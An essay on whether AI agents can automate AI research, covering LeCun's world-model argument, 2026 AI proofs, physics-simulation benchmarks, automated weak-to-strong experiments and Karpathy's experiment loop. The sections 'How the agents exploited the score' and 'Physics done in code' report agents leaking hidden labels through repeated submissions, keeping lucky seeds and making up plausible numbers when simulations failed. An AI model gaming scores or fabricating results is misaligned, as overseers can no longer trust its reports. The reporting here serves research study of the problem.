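Language models also scored far above chance on this test, so they learn something about how the world looks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers took the internal direction that stands for a word in a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that processes images. The second model then identified a different object in that region. Text seems to contain more information about the visible world than "no grounding"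 suggests, though recognising an object falls far short of predicting how it will move.

### LeCun's exception

LeCun makes an exception for code and mathematics. He told Gamble that language models work well there because "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". To solve 2x + 6 = 10, you subtract 6 from both sides and then divide both by 2. Those steps are the reasoning, and you can do them without knowing what x stands for. A sentence about a falling cup is different, because what the cup does doesn't depend on the sentence. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, saying that language models can succeed at difficult abstract reasoning where the structure of language is enough and fail at easier tasks that need grounding.

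LeCun limits the exception, denying that language models are creative mathematicians or computer scientists. In the interview with Manyika, he expects AI to work for a long time as a staff of "diligent research assistants", with people deciding what they work on. He also thinks AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

By LeCun's own account, his exception for code covers writing an AI experiment but not forecasting its result. The researcher who doubled her learning rate from 0.04 to 0.08 made a small change to symbols, which a language model could make without a mistake. But no one can tell from the rules of the programming language alone that the loss will then go up. Working that out from the code and data by doing every multiplication by hand would just be running the experiment very slowly. To know the answer sooner, she needs a shortcut, which she gets from experience of how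 networks behave. LeCun treats forecasts of this kind as the work of a world model.

LeCun's complaints apply to a codebase to different degrees. The one about sensors matters little, because a researcher doesn't need to predict the final value of every weight, which no one can do. The researcher only needs to predict the loss, which is already the kind of summary that LeCun recommends. The long tail of rare cases is less of a problem than usual, because a computer can run the program and score the result. The complaint about planning still applies. LeCun says he can't understand how people even think of building agents that don't predict the consequences of their actions before they act. This concern extends to an agent that edits training code, especially when its next action is to start a month of training.

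### Whether abstract thought needs a body

Some people think the exception is too generous, because abstract thought itself depends on the body. The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez make the best-known version of this argument in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), where they claim that people understand mathematics through metaphors drawn from physical experience. In their view, arithmetic begins with collecting objects into piles, and people think of numbers as places along a path and sets as containers. It seems obvious that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 because we've all put two piles together and found that the order made no difference.

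In *LLMs learn the shadow of the world through language*, the AI researcher François Fleuret (2026) makes a similar claim about language models. He says that even the most abstract things a human brain produces are anchored in a world model that doesn't depend on language. In his view, people's language is a shadow of the world model they already have, and a language model, which has only the language, gets a shadow of that. If he is right, a language model that does mathematics has only a second-hand grasp of the terms it uses.

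According to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't make the leap from evidence to new axioms because they have no embodied simulation of the world. Philosophers call this leap abduction. The usual example is Albert Einstein, who imagined what a person would feel inside an elevator and arrived at a new principle about gravity.

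Zahavy extends the claim to mathematics, but in a weaker form. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that he says the simulation must suit the subject, and that for mathematics it would be a simulation of formal systems, which doesn't require a body. By the same reasoning, the right simulation for AI research would be one of training runs, so a system would need a research world model rather than a body.

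Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, replies that having a body is only one way to reach such insights. He separates an idea's origin from what someone needs to use it. People may have built mathematical concepts from bodily experience, but a reasoner without a body can still learn them from what people wrote. This seems right. Lakoff and Núñez could be entirely correct about the origin of arithmetic, and a language model might still be able to do it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) adds that even Einstein's insight may have depended less on bodily feeling than on a relation that the thought experiment happened to reveal.

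Farmer's own evidence is one case. Given a figure from a model of gravitational waves, an AI model proposed that the mathematical structure behind the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass, and then verified this. He admits that a single case can refute the claim that AI models can't do this, but can't show that they do it reliably.

### The mathematics of 2026

Much stronger evidence arrived in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic released one and OpenAI released the other later the same day. The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For the grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

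determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger grids both formulas have an enormous number of terms. There is a well-known shortcut for the determinant, so that the number of additions and multiplications grows only like a fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. The conjecture says that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least like

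e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* above zero. A fixed power *n*ᵏ is the same as e^(k × log n), and however large *k* is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n. So no fixed power is enough. Mathematicians had built up a whole research programme, geometric complexity theory, to attack a closely related question. Neither proof uses it.

The same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect a set of points, such as towns on a power grid, as cheaply as possible when each possible link has a price. The running time of the best earlier method that used no randomness grew very slightly faster than the size of the network. The new algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the network's size, which nobody had achieved without randomness despite decades of trying. Khanna, Putterman and Song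 write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and that they verified and simplified the work. Aaronson mentions that his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

Multiplying two *n* by *n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved ω is 9/4, although Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it is 2. A system that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would not have reached this result.

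These results rule out the strongest form of the claim about bodies, because systems without bodies proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. They don't test the claim about origins, because the models learned their concepts from human mathematicians. The results also count against the idea that a language model needs experts' answers to train on, since nobody had answered these questions. Marcus could fairly point out that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs by explicit rules, which makes the whole system partly symbolic. But Lean only checks proofs that something else has come up with.

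The results support LeCun's exception but not the limit he puts on it. The spanning tree algorithm would seem to count as creative computer science if a person had found it. Human proofs reuse old tricks all the time, so the VP ≠ VNP proofs can be creative even if, as Aaronson says, both seem to end with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. The better defence of LeCun is that people had posed all these problems long before. The results show that AI can find new ways to solve known problems, but they don't show how good it is at choosing which problems to work on.

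### Why a proof is easier to find than a good experiment

Mathematics is still an imperfect test of whether AI can do AI research, partly because a computer can check a proof exactly. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's Lean code at 17.4 million lines. No person could read all of that carefully, but Lean can check every step. Training runs have no such check, since a small gain may be luck and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one.

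The cost of testing an idea matters even more. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in a thousand works and an agent can't tell which. If each test costs one cent, the agent will spend about $10 on average before it finds an idea that works. If each test is a training run that costs $10,000, it will spend about $10 million. Only the second agent badly needs to predict which ideas are worth testing. A proof attempt can cost more than a cent, but a failed one uses only the computing time spent writing and checking it, and the agent can usually abandon a bad line of argument halfway.

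The proofs couldn't have come from blind trial and error, for a reason LeCun himself gives. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the theory that a computer can solve any problem if it can search through possible answers and recognise a good one. Most interesting problems turned out to have far too many possible answers to search. Each extra step in a proof multiplies the number of possible proofs, so a system that finds a long one must be fairly good at guessing which steps will help. Such guessing is a kind of prediction about an abstract subject, which makes it harder to believe that language models are incapable of prediction in general. But these guesses are about what follows from a set of axioms, and all the relevant facts are already given. An agent predicting the result of a training run has to guess about something it can't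 derive, because the result also depends on billions of words of data and on what the network happens to learn from them.

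## How far AI research is digital and measurable

An agent that can't predict the result of a training run can still start the run and read the result. How much AI research it can do this way depends on step 2 of the digital argument, the claim that AI researchers do their work in code and measure its results there. The claim is easy to accept for a five-minute run on one chip, but harder for a run that keeps a data centre busy for weeks or a change meant to make a chatbot more helpful, even though researchers do both by editing code.

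### What "digital" covers

In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says an AI system can practise a task only if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, so that the system can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sets stricter conditions: everyone should agree on what a good solution is, a check should take a few seconds, many checks should run at once, the result should track quality closely, and it should rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

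Both lists are about training, but much the same properties decide how far an agent can get in research by trying things out. Step 2 runs four of them together: a program can run the work, reset it, copy it and log it; an attempt is fast; an attempt is cheap; and the result is a number. They often come apart. (A GPU, in the table, is the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training.)

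| Kind of work | A program can run, reset, copy and log it | Fast | Cheap | Result is a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by a program such as Lean | Yes | Checking usually is, finding a proof may not be | Usually | Yes: 1 if valid, 0 if not |
| Faster GPU routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: the running time |
| Small training run | Yes | Minutes to hours | Fairly | Yes, though luck affects it |
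| Training run at the largest scale | In principle, but a second copy costs as much as the first | No | No | Yes |
| Change meant to make a model more useful to people | The training, but not the people | Training may be, people's reactions take longer | Varies | Only a stand-in, such as a rating |
| Laboratory experiment in biology | Partly, with robots | Seldom | Seldom | Often |

The last column doesn't distinguish AI research from biology, because a biologist who measures what share of cells a drug kills also gets a number. The main differences from machine learning research are that she can't return the cells to their earlier state and try again, and that she has to wait for them to grow.

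By that standard, a training run at the largest scale is much like the biology experiment. It happens entirely in code, but it is slow, and so expensive that few companies could afford to repeat it to check whether the result was luck. Even Karpathy's small runs take five minutes each, longer than the few seconds that Wei says a check should take. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster. If he is right, the advantage that the digital argument relies on comes largely from speed, and some work in code is slow.

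The GPU routine is an odd case because its running time depends on physical properties of the chip, such as how quickly it can move data in and out of memory. But a program can measure that time, so an agent can find out which of two routines is faster without knowing why.

### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed how much of AI development AI could take over. According to the Forum's transcript, Amodei expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next models, which would speed up development. He said some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. But he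 said AI can't speed up every part of this process, and gave chips, chip manufacturing and model training time as examples.

The argument that AI research is digital leaves out chips and their manufacture. Training time is harder to exclude, because training is work in code. An agent that writes the training program in a minute instead of a week still has to wait for the run to finish, although it could shorten the wait by finding a faster GPU routine or a better optimizer.

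Hassabis was more cautious. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate partly because their output can be verified. In the natural sciences, he said, you won't necessarily know whether a chemical compound you've made or a prediction about physics is correct, and you may have to test it by experiment, which takes longer. This matters for self-improvement because a system has to identify which of its changes were improvements before it can build on them. He said that "hardware in the loop", as in robotics, may limit how fast such systems can work.

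He didn't say where machine learning experiments belong, and they seem to fall between his two groups. Their code is as easy to run as any other code, but nothing checks their results as exactly as Lean checks a proof. A researcher who thinks a certain mixture of training data produces better models has to train models on it to find out, much as a chemist has to test a compound, although the researcher's test is usually quicker.

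Hassabis also thought that coming up with a question or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that AI might lack one or two ingredients for it. He named world models and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after the original training) as problems researchers would have to solve if self-improvement "doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". He therefore treated world models as a fallback, and did not claim that AI needs them before it can improve itself. That fits the weak conclusion of the digital argument, though his doubt about hypotheses is a doubt about premise 5.

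### Physics done in code

Some work has all four properties and still demands knowledge of a physical setup. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, gave AI agents 30 published physics papers whose main results came from computer simulations. Each agent received the paper and a list of the results to reproduce, and had to write the simulation from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper themselves and had chosen ones that a computer could finish within a few hours. The score was

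overall = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

where "method" is whether the agent identified the right equations and "data" is how well its numbers matched the true ones. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for method, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness, which comes to 34% overall. No agent fully reproduced a single paper, which would have taken more than 90% on all four.

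In a task about very short laser pulses, the agent left out a step that puts data in the right order. This moved the centre of the pulse from time zero to 500 femtoseconds earlier, so the time window the agent was supposed to report was almost empty. Such mistakes often produce no error message. A physicist expecting a pulse would have seen that something was wrong, but Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never reasoned backwards from a strange result to its cause. When their simulations failed, some agents made up plausible numbers.

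Another task concerned the structure of atomic nuclei. The paper's equations included how the particles in a nucleus affect one another, but the agent solved a simpler version in which each particle moves through a fixed field. Its figures for the size and total binding energy of the nuclei were reasonably good, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million.

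Knowledge of physics would have helped in two ways. Papers leave out details, and a physicist can fill them in because she knows which simplifications are acceptable for a given system. She can also recognize when a result can't be right. This requires knowing about more than code, but it doesn't require a body, since physicists understand quarks without touching them.

A machine learning experiment can go wrong without producing an error message. If a bug lets the answers to a test leak into the training data, the program runs normally and reports an excellent score. A researcher who knows roughly what score to expect will be suspicious, while an agent with no expectations may report a breakthrough. Running the code and reading the score therefore isn't always enough. But the researcher's suspicion comes from knowing how networks behave, so the example doesn't show that AI research requires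 a model of the physical world.

The agents in *PRBench* are now old, and current models know a great deal of physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine questions with definite answers that models seemed to get wrong. In three sets of questions from public sources, the physicists blamed the question or the grading for 148 of 152 apparent errors. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The grading program gave it zero, although the official answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. On CritPt, a set of advanced questions written by experts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3%. With corrected grading and some repaired questions, it scored 87.5% on the 54 questions the physicists kept.

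Agents do much worse when they have to plan the research as well. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 56 projects that physicists had carried out, with only the kind of instructions a supervisor might give at the start. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27.4%. Physicists also reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts and judged that, of the 143 that failed, 48% involved a lack of rigour and 34% a lack of physical intuition, though an attempt could have both problems. In some, the agent checked its answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In others, it kept adjusting the wrong setting because it hadn't recognised the source of the problem. Outright mistakes about physics were less common. The usual obstacle now seems to be judgment about which parts of a problem matter, which machine learning researchers also need when a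 training run goes badly.

### When the number is right and the research isn't

You et al. graded every attempt in two ways. A program checked the numbers, and an AI reviewer checked the rest of the work against requirements that the physicists considered essential. Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts but passed both checks in only 27.4%, so about two in five attempts with correct numbers failed the AI reviewer's check.

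A *proxy measure* is an easily measured quantity that stands in for what someone really wants. Correct numbers are a proxy for sound research, and user ratings are a proxy for usefulness. A proxy can work well until someone tries hard to raise it, as an agent does when it runs hundreds of experiments to improve one score. The proxy can then fail because some ways of raising it may do nothing for the real goal.

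In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* made a related objection to forecasts of very fast automated research. Some parts of training have simple measures, such as the loss or how much text a system can process in a given time, but the article argued that these weren't what limited progress. Much of the rest is harder to measure. The article's example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The article doubted that AI supervision could monitor a quality like that. Anthropic has since tested automated research on similar problems.

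### A score for learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one, ideally doing as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

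The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues and gives the formula

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the same student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In this invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

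The real experiment used the same task of choosing between replies, with a teacher of about half a billion weights and a student of about four billion. Each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They came up with their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000 in total. With the invented figures above, the humans' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

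Some of the methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This was meant to teach the student the reliable patterns before it trained on the doubtful labels.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and the agents' 800 hours is far more than two people work in a week. The agents could also submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the PGR for each, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. But $22 an hour is cheap for a researcher, so the agents' performance would be impressive even if they did less well in a fairer comparison.

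When every agent started without a suggested direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps also did worse than agents that planned for themselves, which tended to test an idea with little compute before committing to full training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. That may be true when each run takes two hours, but trying that many ideas would be very expensive at the largest scale.

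### How the agents exploited the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. Two further tasks involved judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. For the code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Neither trick would help to supervise an AI system on questions that nobody can check.

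Agents also exploited the scoring system. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers, but an agent could submit predictions and get a PGR score back. Because each example had only two possible labels, an agent could submit its predictions twice, changing only its answer to one example, and the higher score would reveal the correct label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starts and kept the luckiest result.

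None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. But the experiment was better protected than most research environments, because it had a single objective score, held on a separate server, and its designers had worked hard to make cheating difficult.

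### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method can overfit its test even without cheating. Wei points out that this doesn't matter for some problems. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves the best, can look for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size. The solution doesn't need to be useful for anything else. Overfitting does matter for a training method, because people want to use it on other data and other models.

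Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods on the mathematics and code tasks, adjusting the hyperparameters but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

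Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they hadn't found a good way to get judgments out of the larger model, and they tested only one idea, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. But it shows that a PGR close to 1 on small models is little guarantee that a method will work on a large one.

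In a later, more successful experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy, with several public benchmarks for each. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had worked with. In a test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a method within 60 hours that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, after Anthropic's usual training, closed 72%. The company found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, though it relied on another Claude model to spot them.

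This is fairly good evidence that AI can help improve something as vague as sycophancy. Researchers measured it with several benchmarks, held some back, and found that the gains mostly carried over to those. But Anthropic describes even its more realistic tests as proxies, and it didn't check whether the gains would last through a lot of further training on other tasks. It also rejected methods only if they damaged abilities it had decided in advance to measure, so a method could have done harm that nobody looked for.

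### Where step 2 holds

For proofs, step 2 holds almost completely, although Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. It holds nearly as well for GPU routines, because running time is what researchers want to reduce. They also have to test that the output is correct, since a routine can run faster by skipping part of the calculation.

Small training runs happen entirely in code and produce a number, so step 2 is true of them. But researchers usually use that number to predict what would happen with other data or a larger model, and the prediction can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that relied on the small runs would have discarded those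 ideas.

A run at the largest scale removes much of that uncertainty, because it trains the model the company wants. The work is still done in code and its result is measurable, but an agent can't learn much by trial and error if it gets only a few trials.

Only half of step 2 holds for changes meant to make a model more useful. Researchers can make the change in code, but they care about what happens when people use the model, and any score they compute beforehand only predicts that. Better benchmarks can improve the prediction, as the sycophancy results suggest, but someone still has to notice when a model scores well and annoys its users.

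## Why experiments run in code still have to be predicted

An agent can write down a hundred ideas for improving a training run in the time it takes to test one. Training runs take anything from minutes to months, so someone has to choose which ideas to test, and choosing well requires predicting roughly what each run will show. This is the main objection to premise 5, the claim that language models lack no other predictive ability that AI research needs. It applies even if the rest of the digital argument is correct. A researcher who works entirely in code, gets every result as a number, and knows nothing about cups or gravity still has to predict how her experiments will turn out.

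Researchers tend to say they have more ideas for experiments than they can run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Most said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit, and they guessed that progress overall would be 2 to 20 times faster. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. The sample is small and came from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviews date from March 2024. But agents have greatly reduced the work of coding since then, which has probably made runs even scarcer relative to ideas.

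The five disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One called choosing experiments a crucial skill, but thought many people were already good at it and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, in which case choosing better could help a great deal.

### Liu's "vibe training"

Ziming Liu's *AI4AI needs its own "world model"* makes the objection most directly. Liu wants a model that can predict, for example, how doubling the learning rate would change the training curve, which traces the loss over the whole run. Predicting the final loss alone is not enough, because a researcher would treat a run whose loss fell smoothly very differently from one that nearly failed halfway, even if both ended at the same loss.

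Liu thinks the best researchers already have such a model in their heads, and he calls the skill "vibe training". He says it comes from seeing many experiments and working out rules of thumb that fit them. But most researchers spend their careers in one part of AI, so their rules may hold only there. Liu once argued with a friend in computer vision about a trick that had improved results in every case the friend had seen. Liu suspected that it would hurt a language model, and when the friend tried it, it did. This is one anecdote about an unnamed trick, but it shows how an experienced researcher can be confidently wrong about a neighbouring field.

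People also see few experiments. Liu considers three to five rounds a day productive. At five a day, 250 days a year, a researcher would see 12,500 results in ten years. At twelve runs an hour, Karpathy's *autoresearch* loop could produce that many on one chip in about six weeks, though all would be about the same small model.

Liu claims that the field hasn't yet had time to develop the language for researchers' intuition, since ChatGPT was three years old when he wrote. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a language model can learn things that its training text never states. One network, for example, learned to track an Othello board that nobody had described to it. So a language model might learn to predict training even though the field has no settled vocabulary for it. The lack of vocabulary does suggest that reading papers may not be enough, since they leave out much of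 what experienced researchers know.

Liu's remedy is to give AI systems far more experience than any person has, using toy models, very small networks trained on simple artificial tasks. In an earlier essay, *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025), he complained that researchers drop a toy model as soon as it gives the result they wanted, instead of playing with it from every angle. He now wants to generate toy models automatically. An agent would pick one at random, experiment on it and report anything interesting, while Liu looks for the underlying rules. He admits that toy models may not behave like real ones.

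### Research taste

Choosing experiments well takes more than predicting their results. Oliver Sourbut's essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* (2025) describes research as improving one's world model of some subject, and names three things that determine how much research gets done. *Throughput* is how many experiments you run, *modelling efficiency* is how much you learn from each one, and *exploration quality* is how informative the experiments you choose are.

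The researcher testing learning rates can improve all three. A second chip would let her run more experiments in the same time. She would learn more from the failed run at 0.08 if she treated it as a clue about the early steps of training as well as a reason to avoid that rate. Repeating the 0.04 run to check whether the result was luck may be her most informative choice, even though she has no reason to expect a lower loss.

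Sourbut defines research taste as a learned feel for the value of information. An experiment has value in this sense if you can't already tell how it will come out and the result would change what you do next. Judging either condition requires a forecast and a sense of how uncertain it is. If a researcher is 99% sure that a rate of 0.16 will ruin the run, trying it will teach her almost nothing. The senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story made the same kind of judgment when he told the intern not to bother.

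Sourbut says a system could only partly make up for poor taste by thinking harder. Even the fastest and best reasoner, with everyone's general knowledge, would have to run experiments to learn details that nobody knows yet. Good reasoning would help it choose those experiments, but taste comes from experience in the particular field. Taste also goes out of date as the field changes, which happens quickly in AI. He allows that someone with a perfect simulation could experiment inside it, but an exact simulation of a training run would take as much computation as the run itself.

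None of this rules out AI systems with good taste. Sourbut thinks they already have some from their training text and could get more from lab notes and interviews with researchers. They could also share what they observe across many copies, which people can't do. But his essay argues from general principles, without measurements, and one of the researchers Forethought interviewed doubted that past experiments give much guidance about what to try next. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* adds that taste is hard to train because the evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. That essay recommends leaving the ideas to people for now and having AI write the code, look for bugs and watch the runs. This could speed up research considerably, but the objection to premise 5 would still hold, because people would be supplying the missing skill.

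### Choosing one idea out of sixteen

A short calculation shows how much good predictions help. Suppose an agent has sixteen ideas and enough money to run one. The ideas' true gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, and we measure them in standard deviations, which describe how widely values spread around their average. A predictor scores each idea, and the agent runs the one with the highest score. The correlation between the scores and the true gains is *r*, where 0 means the scores don't help predict the gains and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

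expected gain = r × 1.77

The 1.77 is the average value of the highest of sixteen random draws from a bell curve. If the scores were perfect, the agent would always pick the best idea and gain 1.77 on average. When the scores are imperfect, the top idea ranks first partly because it is good and partly because of the predictor's errors. An idea that scores *s* standard deviations above the mean has an average true gain of *r* × *s*. Since the top score averages 1.77, the agent's average gain is *r* × 1.77.

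Without a predictor, the agent would have to run several ideas at random and keep the best. This table compares the two approaches.

| What the agent does | Full runs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one idea at random | 1 | 0 |
| Runs the top-scored idea, r = 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Runs the top-scored idea, r = 0.75 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Runs three at random and keeps the best | 3 | 0.85 |
| Runs six at random and keeps the best | 6 | 1.27 |
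| Runs all sixteen and keeps the best | 16 | 1.77 |

A predictor whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual results is worth slightly more than two extra runs, and one with a correlation of 0.75 is worth slightly more than five. The better predictor therefore saves about $50,000 each time the agent chooses if a run costs $10,000, but only about $1.25 if a run costs 25 cents, in which case the agent might as well run every experiment.

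Generating more ideas is a poor substitute for a better predictor. With 256 ideas instead of sixteen, the 1.77 rises only to about 2.8, so a predictor with *r* = 0.5 would gain about 1.4. Raising *r* to 0.8 with sixteen ideas would gain the same. Extra ideas add little because, as Sourbut shows in *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, the best of *n* ideas improves no faster than the square root of the logarithm of *n* when the quality of ideas follows a bell curve.

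The calculation assumes that the ideas' gains follow a bell curve. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, as one of Forethought's researchers suspected, that assumption is wrong and finding those few matters much more. The calculation also assumes that the predictor is equally good across all ideas. A predictor that spots only the disastrous ones, such as changes that make the program run out of memory, could correlate fairly well with the results and still be useless for choosing among the good ones. Finally, it assumes that a full run reveals an idea's true gain, but luck usually distorts the result. If luck moves the results as much as the real differences between ideas do, a run is itself only a predictor, with an *r* of about 0.71, and running all sixteen ideas gains 1.25 instead of 1.77.

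Whether a language model's *r* is close to 0.75, or close to zero, is something only measurement can settle.

### Running everything

The simplest reply to the objection is to run the experiments instead of guessing. Karpathy's loop does roughly this, and it works well on small models. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it tried about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* says that the agent found them on a 12-layer model and that Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer one. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to train the larger model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and was surprised that the agent found so much.

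The loop has worked for other people too. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, improved a company model by 19% with 37 experiments run overnight. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop that started from almost nothing and wrote a program for matching recordings of Quran recitation to the text. On data it hadn't seen, the program did about ten times better than one that people had worked on for months, which it replaced in the real application.

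This is practical because each run is cheap. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimated that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $73 for 3.04 hours on eight chips, or about $3 per chip per hour. At that price, a five-minute run on one chip costs 25 cents, and 700 runs cost about $175, excluding the cost of the agent. At $10,000 a run, the same search would cost $7 million.

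It would also be mostly failures, because only about 3% of the 700 experiments helped. In terms of the bell curve, this means that an average idea makes the model worse, and that an idea has to be 1.9 standard deviations better than average to help at all. One random run would then find an improvement 3% of the time. The top-scored of sixteen ideas would be an improvement about 13% of the time if *r* is 0.5 and about 23% of the time if *r* is 0.75. Running all sixteen would turn up at least one improvement only 37% of the time. (The real figures would differ somewhat, since the agent kept changing the model it was trying to improve.)

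Some of the 20 changes may also have appeared to help only by luck. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies a similar loop to spacecraft control, points out that the agent searches using single noisy results, whereas a sound claim has to be about the average over repeated runs. Its system therefore repeats the apparent winners from new random starts. The improvement in Karpathy's larger model is also a partial check against luck, but it tests all 20 changes together.

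### The predictions inside trial and error

The agent in Karpathy's loop reads the earlier results before choosing what to try, and it knows a lot about neural networks from its training. Critics replied that older programs for tuning hyperparameters already choose their trials intelligently. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They ran each of nine methods on Karpathy's task three times, for 24 hours each time, starting from a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte. Most methods could change only 14 settings, but one agent could rewrite the training code.

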